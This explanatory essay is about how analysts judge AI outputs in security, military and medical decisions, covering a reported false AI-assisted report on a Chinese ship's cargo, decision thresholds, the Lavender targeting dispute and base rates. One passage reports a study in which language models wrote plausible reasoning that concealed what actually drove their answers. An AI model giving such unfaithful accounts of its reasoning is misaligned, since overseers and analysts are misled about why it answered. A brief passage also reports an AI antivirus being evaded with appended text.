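# How Human Analysts Calibrate Confidence in AI Outputs in Security and Other High-Stakes Decisions

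## What confidence in an AI's claim is, and when it is justified

Calibrating confidence in an AI output means believing it exactly as firmly as the evidence allows. Intelligence officers, network defenders, military targeting staff, police investigators and doctors increasingly have to do this. An AI system gives them a claim, a single statement that can be true or false (this cargo is dangerous, this scan shows a tumour), and someone is going to act on it. The analyst receives the output, judges it and passes the judgement on. The decision-maker acts on that judgement. One person may do both, for example on a night shift at a hospital's security desk. An analyst has to decide whether to believe one particular claim on the evidence at hand, whereas engineers who test AI systems usually ask how good a system is overall.

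### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported a case in which that decision went badly wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and US forces made plans to intercept the ship. According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report only just before the operation. They found that a special operations command analyst had used AI to help put it together, and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

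The outline of how the analyst used AI is public. According to the fullest retelling, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot, which combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst went back to AI a second time to put this result into the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

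The public accounts do not give the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer, any doubt the answer may have expressed, or any check the analyst made before circulating the report. They also do not explain what prompted the late review or which evidence discredited the claim. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. There is no official confirmation of the story. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to the news-agency account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

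The story rests on four anonymous sources, but only two support each of its most vivid details. CNN reported that two sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and that two, including one of the same people, said aircraft were in the air. A day later, ynet attributed both details to all four. The error is small, but it shows how easily a claim can seem better supported as writers repeat it.

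### The terms an analyst needs

An analyst can assess both the likelihood of the claim that the ship carried nuclear components, which is how probable it is, and analytic confidence, which is how well supported that probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can give heads a likelihood of 50 per cent with high analytic confidence. An analyst might also give a stranger's tip about a cargo 50 per cent, but with low analytic confidence, because a single call to the port of loading could move the figure to 5 or 95. When analytic confidence is low, further checking could change the answer. Intelligence services use separate set phrases for likelihood and analytic confidence in their official wording. The ship report went from grounds for a boarding to "entirely false" after one late review, which suggests that its support had been thin all along, however probable the claim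 had looked.

Trust also differs from reliance. John Lee and Katrina See, who research human factors (the study of how people work with machines), distinguished them in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on AI advice. An analyst with forty alerts to clear may rely on a tool they distrust, while another may trust a tool but still wait for a colleague to check before acting. Experimenters often fail to separate the two. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers have used how often people follow the AI's predictions to measure both.

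People can rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is following AI advice further than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting AI advice that is better than one's own judgement. Experimenters have produced both in the laboratory. Diagnosing either error requires knowing how accurate the AI is, and diagnosing aversion also requires knowing how accurate the person would have been alone.

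That makes it hard to call the ship case automation bias, though this is a popular reading. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that it would appear to be a textbook example. The analyst may have shown this bias, but the chatbot's record on such questions and the analyst's checks are both unknown. The label fits the officers further along the chain even less well. They learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report, so they can hardly have been deferring to a machine. They were relying on a colleague's work in a format they had good reason to respect. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave Keating an explanation that needs less guesswork. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it much easier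 to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

A set of probabilities can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. If ten ships in a hundred carry contraband, a tool that assigns 10 per cent to every ship is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a boarding party choose which ships to search. A second tool gives 60 per cent to each of the ten ships with contraband and 50 per cent to each of the other ninety. It discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all the ships it rates at 60 per cent carry contraband and none of those it rates at 50 do. The second tool is much more useful, because anyone with a list of past outcomes can learn to read 60 as "yes" and 50 as "no". Relabelling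 cannot improve the first tool in this way, because it gives every ship the same number.

### Where "justified confidence" comes from

The phrase has two sources, which addressed different problems. Lee and See were concerned with operators of automated equipment, who sometimes relied on it when they should not have and sometimes switched it off when it would have helped. Their aim was appropriate reliance, and they wanted trust to match what the machine could do, not only on average. Trust should also have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the machine's capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular component or moment rather than to the whole system. They listed three kinds of information on which people can base trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For an analyst using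 a chatbot, these correspond to its past accuracy, its reasoning and its intended use.

The phrase "justified confidence" comes from engineering. The international standard on system assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". An engineer who wants others to depend on a system writes an assurance case: a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The 2019 edition of the standard does not cover services in continuous operation, which is how most people now use chatbots. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), gives engineers a structure for the grounds but does not specify exactly how to measure or demonstrate a given property, so they have to work that out themselves.

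The phrase reached national security through the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, credits the term to the assurance standard in its first footnote and cites the standard's principle that heavier dependence calls for stronger grounds. The chapter also notes the human-factors concern that people over-trust and under-trust machines depending on context. The commissioners wanted people who use AI to be able to answer "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" but acknowledged that the means of answering it were poor. AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, those limits are hard to find in advance, and agencies had no common metrics for trustworthiness. The commissioners also warned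 that if systems fail unpredictably, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

Since then, military usage has shifted towards the word "trust". The Department of Defense made trust the desired end state of its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), and planned to base it on testing, live monitoring and user feedback. In 2023 the department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* reports that federal officials spoke of "justified trust" at one of the institute's webinars, and traces the idea to the commission. The vocabulary is now fairly settled, but practice still varies. Schuler discusses the ship case alongside the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, which aims at an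 "AI-first" force, and the department's standing principles that military AI be traceable, reliable and governable. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

The standard and most of the commission's chapter are about confidence in a system, but an analyst needs confidence in a particular claim. A system that is right nineteen times in twenty may be well worth using in an operations room, but one answer in twenty is still false. To be justified, the analyst's confidence has to match both the method's track record and the evidence for the particular claim, though philosophers disagree about whether matching that evidence is necessary.

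### Is a good record enough?

One school holds that it is. Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that tends to yield truths. Ordinary eyesight justifies beliefs in this way even for people who know nothing about retinas. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek carried the idea over to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), under the name computational reliabilism. They began from the fact that large computer simulations are opaque: they run through far more steps than any human could survey, so a demand to follow the steps is a demand nobody can meet. On their view a person may justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, and there are four places to look for signs that it is:

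- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurement;
- robustness, meaning that results hold up when modellers vary the assumptions;
- the history of successes and failures with the same methods;
- the knowledge of experts who build and judge such models.

Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the argument to medical AI. Medical practice supports it well. Alex John London observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and that they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although it is still uncertain why it works. The drugs' record of outcomes in patients justifies prescribing them. A rule against relying on anything unexplained would have denied many people effective treatment.

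Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out the most damaging objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any belief results from a process that belongs to many types at once, each type may have a different success rate, and the theory does not specify which type to use. In the ship example, the process was a chatbot answering a question, but it was also a chatbot reading a cargo manifest, and a chatbot merging a manifest with intercepted signals to infer what was in the hold. The chatbot may have an excellent record of answering questions and no record of making that kind of inference. An analyst who cites its success rate for answering questions is giving an accurate figure that has little bearing on the claim about the ship.

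Reliabilists have a partial reply to this difficulty. Alan Hájek showed in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it troubles every major account of probability, so it gives no special reason to abandon records. Testers can narrow the class until further narrowing stops changing the error rate. A tool that errs more on scanned manifests than on typed ones needs a separate record for each, but testers can ignore the colour of the hull if it makes no difference. This works only where somebody has run enough cases to see which features matter. Where nobody has, reliabilists should conclude that the belief is not yet justified, which is sensible in the case of the ship.

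### Reasons a person can inspect

The rival school thinks that a reliable method is not enough to justify a belief if the believer has no reason to think the method is reliable. Laurence BonJour gave the classic example in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges Norman irrational, and many readers agree, because as far as Norman can tell the belief is a hunch. An analyst who forwards a correct answer from a chatbot of unknown quality is in the same position. Durán and Formanek escape part of this criticism because users can look up their four signs of reliability. But those signs are reasons to trust the method, and on the stricter view a person about to board a ship should also have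 reasons to believe the claim about its cargo.

Chatbots create a new problem for this position because they produce reasons on request. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative and come with coherent explanations and structured arguments, whether or not they are right. The explanations may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since superseded. They gave the models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, which lowered their accuracy, and wrote plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the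 pattern. Reading that reasoning would have made someone more confident in the answer without showing them what had influenced it.

The objection applies to only one of the two things people call reasons, the machine's account of how it got its answer. The other is the evidence for the claim itself, such as the line in the manifest, the intercepted message or the photograph of the crate. A person can open the manifest and read the line, and what it shows does not depend on whether the chatbot described its own reasoning accurately. A person could inspect this evidence even if the model were wholly opaque.

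Not everybody can have a duty to examine the evidence, though. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making. A general who had to read every intercept would have no use for an intelligence service. The reasons account can fairly require only that somebody competent has looked at the evidence and that others could look if they chose to. Conventional reporting often fails to meet even that requirement. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the finished document leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. Although AI hid the grounds of the ship report, the same article raises the hope that AI tools could keep a searchable log of that work.

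### A test in four parts

The two accounts are more useful to an analyst together than apart. A track record shows how often a method fails, and inspectable evidence can reveal a failure in the case at hand. A working test can therefore require a record on similar cases, evidence that this case is similar, a check the claim could have failed, and grounds another person can inspect. In a hypothetical case, an AI tool that monitors a hospital's network flags one server as hacked, and an analyst must advise whether to disconnect it, which would interrupt patient care.

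The analyst needs the tool's record on this kind of flag, meaning how many of the hospital servers it called hacked really were. A vendor's overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute, for the reason Conee and Feldman gave. Such a record can exist only where someone eventually learns the truth. Benk and Sokol raise this problem for the whole idea of calibrated trust, which they argue presupposes a known right answer and a fixed set of options, when many real decisions have neither. Their criticism applies to questions such as how Beijing would respond to a boarding. It applies less to claims such as "there are nuclear components in the hold" or "an intruder controls this server", which are true or false whatever anyone decides. It helps the analyst to separate such factual claims from the larger decision and test them.

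A good record also has to apply to the case at hand. Perhaps technicians were moving archives that night, and the tool mistook the traffic for data theft. If the tool's past cases came from quiet nights, its record is weak evidence about this one. NSCAI suggested that developers document the narrow task for which they designed and tested a system, and called for new tests when users apply it in a different setting. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such documented task, so the analyst has to judge alone whether its record applies.

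The third part is verification, which here means a check whose result would probably differ if the claim were false. Asking the same tool again is a weak check, because whatever caused an error the first time is likely to cause it again. Looking up whether the employee whose account logged in at 3 a.m. was on shift is much stronger, because it has a real chance of turning up an innocent explanation. In the ship case, the second use of AI did not check the claim, since the chatbot would have formatted the report just as neatly whatever the ship was carrying. The claim failed only when officials reviewed it late in the process, using a check that could show it was wrong.

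Last, someone else must be able to examine the grounds for the claim. For the server, the judgement must come with the log entries, the time of the look-up and the name of whoever made it, so that the person who can switch the server off can question them. The assurance standard's principle about dependence implies that how strong each part must be depends on what is at stake. Strength in one part can also make up for weakness in another. For example, a tool with no track record may still have found a real intruder, if the log entries and the shift roster support the finding. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship had little chance to compensate for a weakness in this way, because they did not yet know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

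## Deciding how sure the decision needs you to be

An AI output usually contains several claims, and the action usually depends on only one or two of them. The analyst's first job is to separate these claims. Suppose the hospital's tool reports that a server sent out an unusual amount of data overnight, that an intruder controls it, that the intruder got in with an employee's stolen password, and that the intruder has reached no other machine. Isolating the server (cutting it off from the network) makes sense only if an intruder controls it. The data transfer doesn't establish that, because it could be real and harmless. The stolen password matters to whoever resets accounts, and the reach of the intrusion matters to whoever decides where else to search.

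The analyst then needs a decision threshold for that claim, which is the likelihood above which acting is better than not acting. The threshold depends on how much harm would come from acting on the claim if it is false and from not acting if it is true, so the analyst can set it before looking at the tool's stated confidence. Setting it first matters because estimates of harm are rough, and someone who has already seen "45 per cent" and wants to act can easily adjust them to put the threshold at 44.

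### From two costs to a threshold

Let F be the cost of acting wrongly, here isolating a clean server, and M the cost of wrongly not acting, here leaving an intruder in place. Each counts only the extra cost of the mistake compared with the right choice in the same circumstances. If p is the likelihood that an intruder controls the server, isolating it is a mistake with probability 1 − p and has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of p × M. Isolating is better when

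(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

At the hospital, isolating a clean server does 4 units of harm by postponing scans and making wards work on paper. Missing an intrusion does 6, through stolen records and the damage an intruder could do next. The threshold for isolating the server is therefore an intrusion likelihood of 4 / (4 + 6), or 40 per cent. At a likelihood of 50 per cent, the expected harm is 2 units from isolating the server and 3 from leaving it connected. At 30 per cent, the figures are 2.8 and 1.8, so the server should stay connected. At 45 per cent, the analyst should advise isolating the server even though it is probably clean. This feels wrong to many people, but it follows from the relative harms. Only their ratio matters, so values of 40 and 60 would give the same threshold.

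Wiping a server that is already off the network can require far more certainty than isolating it did. If the intruder is real, leaving the disk intact for now does little harm, say 1 unit, because the intruder can no longer reach it. If there was no intruder, wiping destroys recent records needlessly, a harm of 19 units. The threshold for wiping is therefore 19 / (19 + 1), or 95 per cent. A likelihood of 80 per cent would justify isolating the server but not wiping it. An analyst's report that the tool is "reliable enough" is therefore incomplete unless it names the action.

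Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) for a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

### Undoing an action, and waiting

Being able to reverse an action lowers the cost of taking it needlessly. If technicians can reconnect a clean server within minutes, needless isolation might cost 1 unit instead of 4, and the threshold drops to one in seven, about 14 per cent. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since nobody can take back patient records once an intruder has copied them, so leaving the server connected is not automatically the cautious choice. It often helps to look for a milder action with a lower threshold, such as blocking the server's connections to the outside world while the wards keep using it.

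The formula compares acting now with not acting, but an analyst can often wait and find out more. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. The range between the thresholds is wide when a test is cheap, quick and informative, and it can disappear when delay is dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new evidence could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it would probably prevent. Forces watching the Chinese ship may well have had a wide range, since they could have followed it while somebody reread the manifest but could not have undone an armed boarding.

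### Unequal costs in a security operations centre

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, decide whether to escalate each alert for investigation or close it. Missing an attack is usually far worse for them than investigating a false alarm, but many tools display a confidence score without relating it to the consequences of either mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the effect of building those consequences into the display.

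Chowdhury and Tanvir trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public collection of labelled network traffic, and treated each record in the test portion as an alert. They weighted a missed attack 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives an escalation threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. They then compared three displays. The verdict-only display escalated every alert that the classifier scored at 50 per cent or more. The second display showed the raw score, and they assumed that analysts would escalate only at 70 per cent or more. The cost-based display used calibrated scores and recommended escalation from 9 per cent.

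| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Cost-based | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
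| Random forest | Cost-based | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the verdict-only display, the cost-based one cut the total cost by 83 per cent for the logistic regression and 93 per cent for the random forest. The reduction came from accepting about 50 per cent more false alarms. The displays ranked the same when the cost of a missed attack ranged from 5 to 20 times that of a false alarm. The raw-score display was much worse than the verdict alone with one classifier and very slightly better with the other.

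The simulation had no human participants and applied each display as a fixed rule to every alert. A trial with 40 participants is still only planned. The simulation therefore shows how a lower cut-off changes the errors, but not whether a tired analyst would accept a recommendation to escalate an alert that the screen rates at 12 per cent. It also treats every false alarm as equally minor. In a real centre, each false alarm takes attention from the next alert, so F rises as the queue grows, and an overloaded team may need a higher threshold than its managers would choose without considering the queue.

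As a safety measure, the cost-based display also escalated any alert with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, on the grounds that these were the most uncertain. This rule could not have changed any decision, because those alerts were already far above the 9 per cent threshold. It reflects a common confusion between uncertainty about the claim, which is greatest near 50 per cent, and uncertainty about the decision, which arises only near the threshold.

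### The dispute over Lavender

A grave public dispute about such a threshold concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military has used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that it was right about their links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10 per cent would mean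 that about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a fuller statement, the IDF (2024) says that a strike can never be based solely on a person's presence in the database, that an analyst must examine each target independently, and that an operational commander makes the decision. The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the military's own earlier descriptions. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the head of data science in Israel's signals intelligence unit presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" in February 2023, which the organisation believes was Lavender or a closely related system. Michael Schmitt, a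 law-of-war scholar, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that a 20-second check may be only one step in a longer process, though he adds that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the system.

A later Washington Post investigation of the systems, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), complicates both versions. According to the text republished by the NZ Herald, vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the only check required was that the target was male.

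In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post's investigation when they call the account of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect" and write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Post's evidence fits their point about commanders, who chose how much corroboration to demand. But it also confirms that some checks were cursory, which weakens their dismissal of that account. Outsiders cannot determine how common such checks were because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, that would require full access to the systems.

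Even if the 90 per cent figure is accurate, it is an average over a list, and the people nearest the cut-off may be far below it. A list of 1,000 names is 90 per cent accurate if 900 of them each have a 95 per cent likelihood of being fighters and the other 100 each have a 45 per cent likelihood. The figure also covers only whether the man is a fighter, while a strike on a house depends on his being at home as well. If each claim had a likelihood of 90 per cent and the two were independent, both would be true only 81 per cent of the time. Abraham reports several strikes on houses where the target turned out to be absent.

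### Who may set the threshold

A senior officer told Abraham that they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring ones, "we attacked at a lower threshold". They lowered the threshold because targets were scarce, even though killing the wrong person was just as bad on those days. The people who lowered it were also the ones who benefited from doing so. When officers also widened the definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

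The difficulty is milder when the same person would suffer from either mistake. A patient deciding on surgery after an AI has read a scan can personally weigh the harm of a needless operation against that of an untreated tumour. At the hospital's security desk, the harms fall on different people. Managers will blame the security team for a breach, while patients and ward staff live with an outage, so a security chief who sets the figures alone will tend to make M too large. Clinical and security managers should set the 4 and the 6 together, before any alert arrives. They can revise the figures when circumstances change, such as on a night when the server is supporting surgery, but not because a particular alert has fallen just short.

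In war, the people a wrong strike would harm have no say in the decision, and the law only partly protects their interests. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Hamas*, the law permits an attack despite some doubt, and how much doubt is too much depends on the circumstances. Bystanders would die whether or not the target is a fighter, so their expected deaths raise F and reduce M. Where that harm outweighs the military gain, M falls to zero and no likelihood that the target is a fighter is high enough to justify the strike. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, whereas the IDF says it assesses every strike individually.

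Armies commonly handle this by requiring a more senior commander to approve a strike that may kill more civilians. The Cipher Brief defends Israel's decision to raise these limits and extend authority to lower levels of command, on the grounds that a strike within the limit is not automatically approved and that commanders called off many such strikes. But senior officers represent the civilians at risk no better than junior ones do. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, proposes limits set outside the chain of command. The law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding more fighters among civilians. A fixed number would at least be harder to relax on days with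 few targets.

### When the costs share no scale

Many people will object that this arithmetic compares harms that have no common measure. Postponed scans and stolen records are different kinds of harm, and a family's deaths and a fighter's escape differ even more. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. A sign of this is that slightly improving one option still doesn't make it better than the other. If F and M are incommensurable, there is no true ratio between them to use in the formula.

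The usual reply is that anyone who acts under uncertainty already has a threshold. An analyst who isolates a server with a 50 per cent chance of intrusion but leaves one connected at 30 per cent has behaved as if needless isolation were between about 0.4 and 1 times as bad as a missed intrusion. An army that strikes a person who is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter has behaved as if killing the wrong person were at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. People who don't write this ratio down still act on one, but they keep others from disputing it.

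This reply shows that choices imply a ratio, but it doesn't show that the ratio is correct or that the person choosing would endorse it. Someone may also hold that people have a right not to be killed on weak evidence, however large the expected gain. That view still implies a threshold, but the threshold is a fixed minimum set by a duty and doesn't fall as M grows.

For less extreme decisions, a range of costs is often enough. If the hospital's managers agree that a missed intrusion costs 6 but can say only that needless isolation costs between 3 and 5, the threshold lies between 33 and 45 per cent. A likelihood of 70 per cent is then high enough to justify isolation, and 10 per cent is too low. The managers need to agree on an exact cost only if the likelihood falls between 33 and 45 per cent.

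## Finding out how often the system is right on cases like this one

The hospital's managers will isolate a server if the likelihood of an intrusion is above 40 per cent. To estimate this likelihood, the analyst starts with the tool's record. The vendor's brochure gives the tool's accuracy as 99 per cent, which can be true even if most of its flags are false alarms.

### From an accuracy figure to the chance that a flag is real

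Suppose the tool examines 10,000 events in a month and 20 of them are intrusions. It catches 95 per cent of the intrusions, which is 19, and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,980 harmless events, or about 100. The analyst therefore receives about 119 flags, and the chance that any one of them is real is

19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 16 per cent.

The brochure is still correct, because the tool classified about 9,900 of the 10,000 events correctly. But a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. When harmful events are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well a tool handles the harmless ones.

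In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of real cases the tool catches and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is real is

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Catching every intrusion would raise the share of flags that are real from 16 per cent to only 17, while cutting wrong flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 66. A higher base rate would also raise it, with no change to the tool. If criminals were attacking hospitals that month and 200 of the 10,000 events were intrusions, the share would be about 66 per cent.

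Trained people often overlook the base rate. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people (*Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, 1978). The correct answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95 per cent.

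A 16 per cent likelihood of an intrusion is below the 40 per cent threshold for isolating the server, though just above the 14 per cent threshold that applies if technicians can reconnect a clean server within minutes. The flag is still a good reason to look at the server next, because it has raised the likelihood of an intrusion eightyfold, from 0.2 per cent.

In practice, analysts aren't given a base rate. It is often easier to count how many of last month's flags proved real, which gives the 16 per cent directly. This works only if somebody investigated the flags, or at least a random sample of them. If colleagues closed 60 without looking and recorded them as false alarms, the count partly reflects their guesses. The count also leaves out the intrusion the tool missed, which is discovered only if someone finds it by other means.

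### How many test cases a claim needs

The 95 per cent and the 1 per cent are estimates from tests, and a short test can't support a strong claim. If a tool's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of getting through 60 cases without an error is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. A tester who sees no errors in 60 cases can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, since a worse tool would rarely do so well.

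Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* By this rule, claiming an error rate under 1 per cent requires 300 cases without an error, and claiming one under 0.1 per cent requires 3,000. The result is an upper limit, so a tool with no errors in 60 cases may have an error rate far below 5 per cent, but 60 cases are too few to show that.

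The hospital's tool can flag harmless events or miss intrusions, and the miss rate is much harder to measure. The vendor can measure the rate of wrong flags on thousands of harmless events, but intrusions are scarce. At 20 intrusions a month, the hospital would need three months to collect 60, and would have to discover all of them without relying on the tool. If the vendor's 95 per cent figure comes from catching 19 of 20 staged intrusions, the true miss rate could be as high as about 22 per cent by the same standard of proof.

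The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred log entries from a single intruder's visit are closer to one case than to 300, and so are 300 rewordings of one question to a chatbot. A run of successes is also weaker evidence if the testers fixed each failure as it appeared and restarted the count, or chose when to stop based on the results.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Even a large, honestly run test measures a system's accuracy only on the cases it includes. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on training for intelligence staff, argues that analysts need to be able to ask what questions an AI tool was designed for, whether the data behind it are comparable to the data at hand, and what its output represents. The essay says they don't need to know how to build such tools.

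A tool can become much less reliable on data unlike the data it was tested on, without anyone noticing. Suppose the vendor tested the hospital's tool on office networks, where large transfers at 3 a.m. are suspicious, but hospital scanners send large files at all hours. If that raises the rate of wrong flags from 1 to 3 per cent, the tool still looks 97 per cent accurate, but the chance that a flag is real falls from 16 to 6 per cent. The analyst should ask for results from other hospitals, broken down by type of machine, or run the tool on the hospital's own past logs.

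A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one the vendor tested. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes this problem in driver-assistance systems. Drivers often learn about new capabilities from software update notes, and aren't tested on whether they understood them. At least one study also found that people who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Users can't be counted on to notice when a system gets worse, and physicians have missed a decline in an AI adviser's reliability. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor which version produced each published figure, and ask to be told about each update. It can also keep a fixed set of its own past cases and rerun them whenever the version changes.

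Security differs from most medicine because intruders can study the tool and adapt to it. In 2019 researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber found that they could get most malicious files past an AI antivirus product made by Cylance by adding text from a video game to them. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks is a poor guide once attackers have had time to experiment with the product. More relevant evidence would come from a recent test in which skilled people knew how the tool worked and could keep trying until they got through, and from a list of real intrusions found without the tool.

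Rare cases barely affect an average accuracy figure. A chatbot that has summarised 5,000 cargo manifests correctly may never have been tested on one for nuclear components, so the analyst needs to know how many cases of that kind the test contained. With fewer than 60, even a perfect score can't support a claim that the error rate is under 5 per cent. Sometimes there are none, because many intelligence questions concern unprecedented events, for which no comparable data exist. The essay on intelligence training makes this point and concludes that analysts will still need their traditional skills for such questions. A tool's output on them can suggest where to look, but any likelihood based on that output deserves low analytic confidence until other evidence supports it.

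Vendors have an interest in choosing tests their products pass. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported discrimination of 76 to 83 per cent, meaning how often the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the figure was 63 per cent, where random guessing would score 50. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Differences between hospitals, and in how each team defined sepsis, may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that bought the tool because of Epic's figures would still have been misled.

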